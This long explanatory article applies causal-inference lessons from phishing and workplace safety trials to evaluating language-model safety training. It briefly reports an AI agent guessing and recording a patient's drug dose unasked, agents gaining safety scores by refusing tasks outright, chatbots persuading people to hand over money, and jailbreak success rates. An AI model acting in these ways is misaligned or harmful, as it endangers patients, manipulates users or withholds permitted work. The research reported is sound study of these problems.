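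Among models built on the same base, the data fit a simple causal chain well, in which general problem-solving affects instruction-following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning. The causal directions depend on strong assumptions, for example that the relationships are linear and that the same chain holds for different bases. The leaderboard also measures capability rather than safety, but a shared base can confound safety scores in the same way.

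### Giving every model the same preparation

Some models do better on a test because their developers trained them on that kind of task, for instance by legitimately including many multiple-choice questions in the training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, in which the training data includes the test questions themselves. The paper's remedy is to give every model the same task training before testing it, an approach now known as *train-before-test*.

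They applied it to 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × newer + r + error

C is the amount of computation used in pre-training, r is the accuracy of guessing, and c is the point below which models do no better than guessing. "Newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. So θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation.

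Newer models were ahead by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to less than one point.

To check the method, they created a gap whose cause they knew. They took older models, fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data, and compared the copies with the originals:

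| Comparison | Test | Gap before equal training | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 points | under 1 point |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 points | under 1 point |
| Fine-tuned copies and originals | MMLU | 8.6 points | under 1 point |
| Fine-tuned copies and originals | GSM8K | 22.3 points | under 1 point |

Changing the format of other tests had a similar effect. On ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability, newer models had almost no advantage over older ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. This suggests that the newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests, rather than that they had memorised the answers.

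How well the method works depends on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. An evaluator could therefore change the result by choosing a different dataset, much as an employer could by choosing which staff to match.

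Their alternative needs almost no data. It uses reinforcement learning, first on a single example with a known answer and then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, the model answers each question several times and is rewarded for the most common answer. Changing the first example moved accuracy by less than 1%. With this preparation, the average 27-point gap between a 7-billion-parameter base model and its fine-tuned versions almost vanished, although models trained on a stronger model's outputs kept an advantage.

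Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But their "before" figures come from the original papers, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap. Also, a base model trained with reinforcement learning on the test questions is no longer untrained. The result shows that the base model could catch up with a little training, but not that fine-tuning did nothing. Someone who uses the models as released still gets better answers from the fine-tuned ones.

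Train-before-test is awkward for measuring safety. If researchers taught every model to refuse harmful requests before testing refusals, they would erase the difference they wanted to measure. They could instead use harmless questions to teach only the format of the test, but harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safe behaviour, and might weaken it more in some models than in others. The method also requires access to a model's weights, or at least permission to fine-tune it.

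### Few developers and almost no untrained models

Models from one developer often share a base, training data and a safety team, so each extra model adds less information than an independent one would. Suppose ten developers have released four models each, and half the variation in safety scores lies between developers. The 40 models then pin down an average about as precisely as

40 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 16

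independent models. If each developer gives all its models the same kind of safety training, there are only ten kinds to compare, however many models each developer releases.

Researchers can allow for the dependence between related models when they calculate margins of error. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treated each family of models as one group. Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole developers, which gave a range of +0.17 to +0.97 for their correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. Even that range is rough, because the sample included only eight developers. Developers are not fully independent either. For example, the Indonesian models in XL-SafetyBench include one based on Google's Gemma 2 and another on Meta's Llama 3.

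Poor overlap is harder to fix. Nearly all leading public models have had safety training, so hardly any untrained models of similar capability are available for comparison. A regression then has to extrapolate from small or old models to large new ones, as LaLonde's did from better-off men to poor ones. Adjusting for developer makes matters worse, because if a company safety-trains everything it releases, the training's effect is part of the company's average and the adjustment removes it.

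Adjusting for capability can also bias the estimate, because researchers usually measure capability on the finished model, which makes it a post-treatment variable. Suppose safety training raises a model's safety score by 10 points but also makes it refuse some biology questions, which lowers its score on a knowledge test by 4 points. If each extra point of knowledge normally goes with one extra point of safety, the adjusted estimate is 10 − 1 × (−4) = 14 points, which overstates the effect by 40%. If the training had raised the knowledge score instead, the adjustment would understate the effect.

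Pre-training computation and the base model's score are safer to adjust for, because both are fixed before post-training begins. But developers of closed models often publish neither. Ren and colleagues could find or estimate the computation for 21 of their 26 chat models.

### Why researchers still make these comparisons

For closed models, a comparison of finished products is often the only evidence available. Outsiders cannot remove the safety training from such a model or obtain its earlier checkpoints, and training a comparable model would cost them far too much.

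A company choosing between two models can also use these comparisons to learn which one behaves better in its own kind of work, without knowing whether the training, the base model or the data made the difference. The comparisons can also undermine a developer's claim about its safety training. If the developer credits that training for a score that models of the same capability reach anyway, the score is poor evidence that the training worked.

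A large gap between models is informative even when its cause is unknown. In XL-SafetyBench, 2.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8% against Mistral-Large-3. The selection of attacks and a difference in general ability might explain some of this gap, but their effects would have to be extraordinarily large to explain all of it. The developers' decisions probably account for much of the gap, although the scores don't show which decisions.

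How far to trust the adjustment for smaller gaps depends on how large its errors usually are. LaLonde measured such errors for job training, and researchers could do the same for safety training with open models. They would estimate the effect of safety training by comparing different public models, then check the estimate against pairs that differ only in the safety step.

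## Random assignment of staff to training

An employer can choose at random which staff to train, whereas researchers who compare finished AI models have to work with whatever training the developers chose. If a company with 4,000 staff picks 2,000 of them at random for training, then motivation, job and past carelessness have no influence on who gets trained.

In the notation of potential outcomes, a lottery gives

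E[Y(0) | drawn] = E[Y(0) | not drawn]

where E is the average over all the draws the company might have made. Selection bias is therefore zero on average. This covers traits that nobody measured, which matching cannot do. The two groups also have the same average Y(1), so the difference between them estimates the average training effect over everyone in the lottery, including people who would never have volunteered.

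### An unlucky draw

A random draw can still produce uneven groups. In the invented company where half the staff are careful and half careless, the lottery might put 1,020 careless people in the trained group and 980 in the other. That alone would leave the trained group's click rate 0.4 points higher. Luck also affects who clicks on the day. With a click rate of about 15% and 2,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 points either way. With 200 in each group, it is 7 points. Unlike selection bias, this error shrinks as the groups grow, and researchers can calculate its likely size.

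*Content, Nudges and Incentives* describes a trial in which random assignment seems to have produced uneven groups. Employees in the training group saw a training page whenever they entered their password on a fake phishing site, while those in the control group saw no such page. In the training group, 151 of 500 people entered their password at least once, compared with 127 of 510 in the control group. Nobody saw the page before their first mistake, so it cannot have caused this gap of 5.3 percentage points. A gap at least that large would occur in about 6% of random assignments with groups of this size.

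### People who skip the course

Some of the people drawn for training never take it. Suppose the invented company invites its 2,000 drawn staff to a course that cuts the click rate of anyone who attends by 40%. Of the careful people invited, 80% attend, but only 40% of the careless do. Afterwards, everyone gets a fake phishing email:

| Group (invented numbers) | People | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
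| Invited and attended | 1,200 | 84 | 7.0% |
| Invited, did not attend | 800 | 160 | 20.0% |
| Everyone invited | 2,000 | 244 | 12.2% |
| Not invited | 2,000 | 300 | 15.0% |

Attendees clicked 13 points less often than the people who stayed away, and 8 points less often than the people who were not invited. Both figures are too large to be the effect of the training, because the lottery decided only who was invited. The invited people chose whether to attend, and the more careful ones were keener to do so.

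The *intention-to-treat effect* compares the groups as the lottery formed them:

intention-to-treat effect = 12.2% − 15.0% = −2.8 points

This is what the company gains per person by sending out invitations, no-shows included. To get the effect on people who attend because of the invitation, known as *compliers*, divide by the difference in attendance:

effect on compliers = −2.8 / (0.6 − 0) ≈ −4.7 points

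The 800 no-shows behave as they would have without an invitation, so the 1,200 attendees must account for the whole difference. This agrees with the true effects in the example, where the 800 careful attendees went from 5% to 3% and the 400 careless ones from 25% to 15%, an average drop of 4.7 points.

Dividing is valid only if the invitation has no effect except through attendance. If it also reminded the no-shows to watch out for phishing, the calculation would wrongly count their improvement as an effect of the course. If some uninvited people got into the course anyway, we would also need to assume that nobody attends only when uninvited. The result doesn't measure how the course would affect the 600 careless people who stayed away, whom the company probably worries about most.

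Analysts sometimes lose random assignment's protection against selection by counting only the people who followed the study plan. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes* (2020), a review of workplace safety education, notes that a Belgian trial in the education sector did this, and that its result may not apply to workplaces where many people skip the training.

### Staff who talk to each other

Trained people may warn their untrained colleagues. If such warnings lowered the uninvited group's click rate from 15% to 14%, the measured effect of the hypothetical course would shrink from −2.8 to −1.8 percentage points, even though the course would have prevented more clicks in total.

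One remedy is to draw whole departments or sites instead of individuals, so that most colleagues who talk to each other are in the same group. The cost is precision. Suppose the 4,000 staff work in 40 departments of 100 people, and 5% of the variation in clicking lies between departments. They then provide about as much information as

4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 672

people drawn one by one. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes* gives both problems as reasons why its authors expected to find few randomised trials of safety education.

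### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho and colleagues analysed a lottery among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, over eight months of fake phishing emails in 2023. The organisation put each person in one of five groups of about 3,950 for the whole study. People in four of the groups saw a training page if they clicked on the link:

- a general page of advice
- a general exercise with questions to answer
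- a page of advice about the email they had just fallen for
- an exercise about that email

People in the control group saw an error page that did not mention phishing. A second lottery split each group into four subgroups, which received the emails in different orders. In the first month, before anyone had seen a training page, the five groups had equal click rates.

There were ten different emails. The "trained" column is the simple average of the four training groups, and differences come from unrounded figures:

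| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% | +0.3 |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% | −2.3 |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% | −2.2 |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% | −2.8 |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% | −0.8 |
| Docusign request | 11.1% | 10.0% | −1.1 |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% | −3.0 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% | −2.1 |
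| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% | −2.9 |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% | −0.3 |

Averaged over the ten emails, the control group had a click rate of 13.8%. The four training groups had rates between 11.9% and 12.2%, on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group, so the format of the training hardly mattered. The choice of email made a far larger difference than training did.

The raw comparison is slightly flawed because, in two of the months, a misconfigured filter quarantined the emails to part of the control group, and the researchers dropped those people's data for the affected month. The trained and control figures for an email can come from slightly different mixes of months. Ho and colleagues also fitted a model that adjusts for the month, the email and the order. It gave an odds ratio of 0.905, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.863 to 0.950. (The *odds* are the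 chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking, and an odds ratio of 0.905 means that training lowered them by 9.5%.) At the control group's average click rate, that is a drop of about 1.1 percentage points. But the model also adjusts for earlier clicks, a post-treatment variable, so it could understate the benefit. The true effect seems likely to be between one and two points.

The 1.7-point drop is an intention-to-treat effect, so it averages over many people who had never seen a training page. The share of staff who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. If it rose steadily, roughly 30% of the people in the training groups had already seen a page when a typical email arrived. Dividing 1.7 by 0.3 gives a drop of about 6 points for those people. This rough estimate assumes that the training did nothing for anyone who had not yet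 clicked, but it suggests that the programme achieved little partly because it reached so few people at a time, not only because the pages were weak.

The design cannot separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the notice that came with it. Everyone in the training groups who clicked learned that they had failed a test, and people in the control group did not. Since most visits to the training page lasted only seconds, the notice may account for much of the training's effect. A sixth group that saw only the sentence "this was a phishing test" would have made it possible to measure the notice's effect separately.

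The study compared employees whom the organisation had randomly assigned to different groups, and most of those in the training groups never completed a session. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, a press release, instead describes the small difference as one between employees who had completed the training and those who had not, which would be a comparison between people who chose differently.

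### People who finished the training

Ho and colleagues report a 19% drop in clicking among people who completed an interactive exercise, based on a separate comparison with people who did not finish it. The 19% is a reduction in the odds of clicking, from an odds ratio of 0.809. For someone with a 15% chance of clicking, the chance would fall to about 12.5%, a 17% reduction.

The static pages of advice showed no such benefit. Completing at least one was associated with an odds ratio of 1.059, which is compatible with no difference. Each additional static session a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

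Completion was not randomly assigned, so selection could explain all of these results, but Ho and colleagues lean towards the view that the interactive version helped. They argue that if conscientious people both finish their training and click less, those who finished the static pages should also have done better.

This argument assumes that finishing means the same thing in both formats. People could finish a static page just by pressing a button at the end, but they had to answer every question before they could finish an exercise. They completed 15.6% of sessions with the general exercise and 32.6% of sessions with the general page. The people who finished exercises may therefore have been more conscientious than those who finished pages.

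The harm from static pages has a similar explanation. Only people who click repeatedly can complete several sessions. The researchers adjusted for the number of earlier clicks, but a few clicks are only a rough measure of carelessness.

The organisation assigned the training formats at random, and the interactive and static groups had almost identical click rates. This comparison can't show whether finishing an exercise reduces clicking, because so few people finished. Even if finishing caused a 2.5-point drop in clicking, it would have lowered the interactive groups' average by only about 0.2 points, which is too little to detect. A better test would randomly give some people a strong reason to finish, such as a reminder from their manager, and then use the complier calculation.

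By contrast, Hydari and colleagues, who did not assign training at random, found that university employees who engaged with the training page repeated their mistake more than those who dismissed it. This fits their idea that harmless mistakes embolden people, though people who engage with the page may also differ in other ways. They also report that repeat clicking largely disappeared after pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails. But each of the 17 campaigns had its own email and its own page, so the effect of a page is hard to separate from the effect of the email that led to it.

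### The annual course

UC San Diego Health did not randomly assign staff to its compulsory yearly course either, so Ho and colleagues could only compare people by how long ago they had taken it. The odds of clicking were 0.2% lower for every additional 30 days since the course, with a confidence interval from 0.4% lower to no change. If the course had a benefit that faded, the odds would have risen over time.

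The timing of training was partly arbitrary, because each person's due date depended on when they had joined and last finished the course. That makes the comparison better than one between staff who volunteered and staff who refused. But on average about 16% of staff were overdue, and they had in effect chosen their own timing.

An employer that has to train everybody can still randomly assign the month each person takes the course. Those with later dates serve as an untrained group until they take it. For new staff, who have not taken the course before, comparing the two groups would measure its effect directly.

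### Lain's two trials

Daniele Lain and colleagues ran two randomized experiments with large employers, and training looked harmful in the first. In *Phishing in Organizations*, a company randomly chose half of 14,733 employees to see a training page whenever they fell for one of eight fake phishing emails. They could leave the page without reading it. The half with training clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), and the half without clicked on about 5.2% (3,087 clicks). A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

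The researchers suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. Of the survey respondents who remembered the page, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe. However, only 151 of the 1,000 people sent the survey completed it, and the random assignment did not test this explanation. Interviews in the second trial lend it some support, because some employees had mistaken the tests for real attacks and thought the IT department had stopped them.

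The same trial also randomised warnings at the top of suspicious emails. People without warnings clicked 3,964 times. Equally large groups with short or detailed warnings clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times, about two-thirds less. The trial could therefore detect a large benefit.

The second trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the lesson from the reminder. It included 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland and sent each of them three fake emails over six weeks in 2021. Some people saw the training page after a failure, which here meant entering a password. Others got a warning email the next morning, with their manager in copy, saying that a second failure would lead to compulsory training. These are four of the trial's nine groups:

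| Group | People | Failed at least once | Of those, failed exactly twice | Of those, failed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training page | 500 | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 529 | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 522 | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Neither | 510 | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |

Restricting the comparison to people who failed at least once is legitimate, because the first failure came before any training. Among these people, the training page had a statistically significant benefit, but most of it lies in the last column, where 0.7% is one person and 7.9% is ten. Among everyone in the lottery, 33 of the 500 people assigned to the training page failed at least twice (6.6%), compared with 40 of the 510 controls (7.8%), a gap that chance could easily produce. Of the 529 people assigned to the warning email, 21 failed at least twice (4.0%), a benefit that is harder to explain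 by chance.

Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people of the threat, not through its content. The warning email worked at least as well as the training page, which supports this conclusion. But the email also involved the manager and warned of a compulsory course, so it was more than a reminder. People who failed a second time then had to take the training, which makes the figures for third failures harder to interpret.

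In other parts of the trial, training people the next day worked about as well as training them immediately, and promising them a box of chocolates for reporting fake emails had no visible benefit. Requiring people who had failed twice to complete the training did not significantly improve their results.

These experiments and the San Diego trial leave the direction of the effect uncertain. An earlier trial by Deanna Caputo and colleagues, cited by Ho and colleagues, found no significant difference over three rounds of fake emails. The pages, emails and employers all differed, so training may help in one place and backfire in another. None of the trials supports a large benefit from a page that people see after clicking. The trials also measure only the effect of adding one form of training, and their control groups were not wholly untrained. The Swiss company's staff, for example, already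 had phishing training when they joined and a refresher every year.

### Safer habits and fewer injuries

In *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (2012), Robson and colleagues reviewed 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007. They found strong evidence that training changes workers' behaviour, but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries, illnesses or symptoms.

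The Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* (2010), an earlier summary of the project, shows how limited the evidence was. Of the 20 trials it counts, 14 were good enough to use. Ten studies measured behaviour, such as posture at a desk or the use of protective equipment on farms, and six of them supported the conclusion. Only five measured health, including cuts among supermarket workers and injuries among farmers, and the effects they found were small and inconsistent. Two-thirds of the programmes were a single session, typically of two hours or less.

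Trials can provide "insufficient evidence" that training prevents injuries even when it does, because injuries are rare and detecting a change in them takes many more people than detecting a change in a common behavior. As an invented example, suppose 4% of workers get hurt in a year, and training prevents a quarter of those injuries. A trial would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the same training raised the share of workers who wear a helmet from 50% to 60%, fewer than 400 per group would be enough. Trials that randomly assign whole worksites would need more people still.

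More recent reviews do not settle the question. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes* included only studies that counted injuries. Four of its eight randomised trials found a significant reduction, including both trials in manufacturing but neither of the two in agriculture. The reviewers rated three of the eight at high risk of bias and the rest at moderate risk. Many of the successful programmes in the review combined education with other measures, and randomly assigning a whole package cannot show what the education contributed.

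One of the eight trials, which aimed to reduce sunburn among swimming pool staff, gave the control group a course too, on preventing injuries to children. Both groups got attention and a lesson, so the difference between them reflects what the sunburn lesson taught. Without a course for the control group, the attention or the experience of being taught could also explain the difference, a problem that also affects the San Diego study.

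Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) summarises 53 reviews published since 2015. Of 90 evaluations of training meant to improve safety performance, only three measured accidents or injuries. Most studies in the reviews were short, and common faults included small samples, poorly designed control groups and no allowance for people who dropped out.

Cybersecurity training shows a similar split between effects on knowledge and effects on behaviour. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* reports that a Leiden University meta-analysis found a medium-to-large overall effect of 0.75 standard deviations. But 48 of the studies measured outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes or intentions, and only 33 measured behaviour, some through self-reports. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the researchers as saying that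 changes in behaviour "can only be observed minimally". An employer that judges its course by a quiz is therefore likely to overrate it, even if it assigns staff to the course at random.

### Trials of doctors who had all been trained

Training staff to use AI is a newer subject, and some of its randomised trials do not randomise the training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan of 58 doctors who had all taken a course on using language models. The researchers randomly assigned which doctors could consult a language model while working through written cases. Doctors with access scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 percentage points after adjustment.

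The lottery makes this good evidence that access helped these doctors. The paper also says that the result underscores a critical need for AI education, but this does not follow, because the trial did not include untrained doctors with the same access. If such doctors had also scored 71%, the course would have added nothing, and if they had scored 45%, it would have accounted for almost the whole gain.

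This was a feature of the design from the start. Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered the trial with at least 10 hours of training as a condition of entry. (LUMS, a Pakistani university whose researchers took part, says that the doctors completed 20 hours.)

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a second Pakistani trial, also tested only trained doctors. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations for six cases. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The course clearly did not make doctors immune to bad advice, but without an untrained group for comparison,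 the trial cannot show how much it protected them, if at all.

To measure what the training does, researchers could hold two lotteries, one for the course and one for access to the AI, which would produce four groups of doctors. Comparing trained and untrained doctors who have access would show how much the course helps people use AI. Comparing trained and untrained doctors who don't have access would show whether the course improves their diagnoses in general.

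### A trial that randomised AI training

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) assigned the training itself at random in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. They recruited 313 adults in the United States through an online platform and kept 274 for the analysis. One group completed a tutorial in which they played a language model going through the stages of its training. The tutorial included examples of how models persuade people. The other group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a particular hotel.

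People who took the tutorial had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot steered them toward. The confidence interval is 4% to 65% lower, so the benefit could be tiny or very large. They also rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 points compared with 51.4.

The control group's video was also a lesson about AI, so both groups spent time thinking about the subject. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in each group, so a general loss of trust probably does not explain the result. However, the participants were paid volunteers who faced the chatbot soon after the lesson, so the study cannot show whether employees would still resist persuasion a month later.

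Resisting persuasion is also not always good, since one of the chatbots was asking for donations to a real charity. Fan and colleagues found that among people who agreed to pay, those with the tutorial gave more to the charity than those without it (an average of $71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). They take this as a sign that people had learned to tell the requests apart. But random assignment does not guarantee that these averages are comparable, because the tutorial changed who agreed to pay. The payers in the two groups may have differed in generosity before the study began, which could explain some of the gap.

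## Training the same AI model with and without the safety step

A lottery makes two groups of employees alike on average, but two copies of a saved language model checkpoint are identical. If a developer gives safety training to only one copy, no earlier difference between the copies can explain a later one, so the comparison has no selection bias.

A *controlled training run* repeats another run with one component changed. The two resulting models then differ only because of that component and chance.

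### From one checkpoint to two models

Suppose a developer wants to know whether 10,000 examples of refusals make a model safer. A good experiment would go like this:

1. Start both copies from the same checkpoint.
2. Train one copy on the refusals. Give the other *placebo training*, which is the same amount of training on similar-looking examples that teach nothing about safety.
3. Keep every other setting the same, including any training that comes later.
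4. Repeat both versions, or arms, of the experiment with several seeds.
5. Give every resulting model the same tests, with the same prompts, settings and scoring.

The placebo is needed because any further training can change a model's behaviour. Without it, the difference between the copies would include both the effect of the refusals and the effect of training on 10,000 extra examples of any kind. The control group in the sunburn trial took a course on children's injuries for much the same reason.

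OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* shows how adding a comparison group can change an experiment's conclusion. The researchers started from one pre-trained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, and another on the same number of documents about AI systems that choose to behave badly. A third copy skipped this step. They then gave all three the same reasoning training and no safety training.

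On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copy with "good" documents scored highest and the copy with "bad" ones lowest, as expected. On all seven tests of behaviour in conversation, both of these copies did at least as well as the copy with no documents, and on one test the copy with bad documents beat the copy with good ones. Comparing only the copy with good documents to the copy with none would therefore have made the good documents look effective. On tests of the models as agents, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

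The researchers suggest that either kind of document may make the subject of AI alignment more salient to the model. But extra training of any sort might have had the same effect. A fourth copy trained on the same amount of unrelated text would have helped distinguish these explanations. Each arm was also run only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Giving both models the same tests can also reveal changes that nobody expected. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give the same prompts to an original model and a modified one. One language model reads some of the answers and proposes a difference between the two models. Another then scores new answers for that difference without knowing which model wrote them. A statistical correction limits the expected share of false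 findings to 5%. When the researchers secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt a certain persona, the method detected the persona every time. The method can show that two particular models differ, but repeating the training might not produce the same differences.

### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

Two training runs with the same recipe produce slightly different models, because the order of the examples and other random choices vary with the seed. Suppose the rate of harmful answers has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across seeds. A developer trains one model with the safety step and one without it, and finds a rate of 12% with the step and 20% without it.

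With 1,000 prompts per model, the margin of error on this 8-point gap is about 3.2 points. With 100,000 prompts it is 0.3 points, so the developer can be almost certain that these two models differ. But two runs of the *same* recipe would differ by 8 points or more about one time in six, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the safety step. Similarly, sending one employee a thousand fake phishing emails would show very little about the course they took, even though it would reveal a lot about that employee.

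The *unit of replication* is therefore the training run. With k seeds per arm and a standard deviation of s between seeds, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the arms is

margin = t × s × √(2/k)

Here t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution. It is large when there are few runs, because the experiment then gives only a rough idea of the spread between seeds. If s is 4 points, the margins are:

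| Seeds per arm | t | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 2.05 | 3.0 |

With three seeds per arm, even a real 8-point benefit would fall within the margin of error. An experiment with one seed per arm can't estimate the spread between seeds, so the developer has to use an estimate from other runs.

### Two base models crossed with two datasets

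In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used controlled runs to find out where language models get their cognitive biases. One such bias is the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

The researchers began with two fine-tuned models that had opposite tendencies. On one measure of belief bias, the influence of prior beliefs on logical reasoning, the OLMo-7B model scored −0.32 and the T5-11B model scored +0.50. The two had different base models and different instruction data (Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5), so either could have caused the gap.

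To separate the two causes, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each dataset, a design they call *cross-tuning*. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, making 12 models. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. To save money, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They checked that their versions kept at least 85% of the original models' improvement on MMLU, a test of knowledge.

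They then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to pairs of prompts. In the anchoring test, for example, a neutral prompt asks the model to choose an allocation, and the other prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Each model then has a list of 32 scores, and the researchers asked whether models with the same base or models with the same dataset had more similar lists. One of their measures was the *silhouette score*. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its group, and b its average distance from those in the other group, its silhouette score is

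(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. These are the averages:

| Models grouped by | Using 32 bias scores | Using 6,000 scores for separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The base model mattered more than the dataset on both measures. On belief bias, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive, whichever dataset was used. But all the silhouette scores were low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The datasets also had an effect, since grouping by dataset did significantly better than chance on the detailed scores.

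Bias scores varied somewhat more between seeds than knowledge scores did, and for some biases one seed gave a score near zero while another gave a much higher one. Even averaged over three seeds, bias scores correlated only loosely with those of the original models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Some of that mismatch may come from using LoRA and the smaller version of Flan.

Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in public models that others had built by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT. This makes the result more convincing, because running the main experiment with different seeds could not show whether it applied beyond OLMo and T5. The sample size for a general claim about pre-training and fine-tuning is the number of base models and datasets, and the main experiment had two of each. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the "base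 model" effect reflects more than pre-training data.

Nobody had designed these datasets to change cognitive biases, and fine-tuning may have far more influence on behaviour that its examples directly address. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same base models on different datasets and recorded the stances they took on contested subjects. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca instead raised that share by 1 point and the share in favour of immigration by 15 points.

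Bhatia and colleagues then added *preference training*, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the accepted one over the rejected one. With standard data, this usually changed the models' stances less, and the accepted and rejected answers often took the same side. When the researchers built pairs that took clearly different sides, preference training could change the models' stances. The effect of a training stage therefore depends heavily on its data.

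### Safety first, then helpfulness

Developers often fine-tune a model further after its safety training, so the order of the stages may matter too. Plaut (2026) tested this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using agents that work with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate but easy to do carelessly. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how much. An agent based on Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the records, but after safety training it asked the user to confirm the amount.

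Plaut took four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and gave copies of each model preference training for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other (in both orders), or for both at once. Each of the three seeds split the 144 tasks differently into 72 for training and 72 for testing. Two language models acted as judges, scoring safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. An agent trained on one judge's scores was always tested with the other judge.

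To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut calculated

persistence = (safety after S then H − safety after H only) / (safety after S only − safety after H only)

A value of 0 means that helpfulness training completely undid the safety training, and 1 means that it undid none of it. Plaut ran everything at two settings for how far training could move the model, and the average was 0.84 at both, though individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, hardly any helpfulness survived it, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04.

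In both orders, the agents ended up closer to the result of safety training alone. One explanation is that the safety data had a stronger effect than the helpfulness data, and Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was generally ineffective. The design also lacks a placebo, because agents trained on S then H had two rounds of training while those trained only on H had one. Adding a group that received neutral preference training before H would show how much of the difference came from the content of the safety training.

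Across all the arms, agents that became safer also became less helpful, and changes in one score accounted for 77% of the variation in changes in the other. This pattern held even when agents were trained on both goals at once. Part of the gain in safety may come from agents doing less, because an agent that refuses a task outright typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness.

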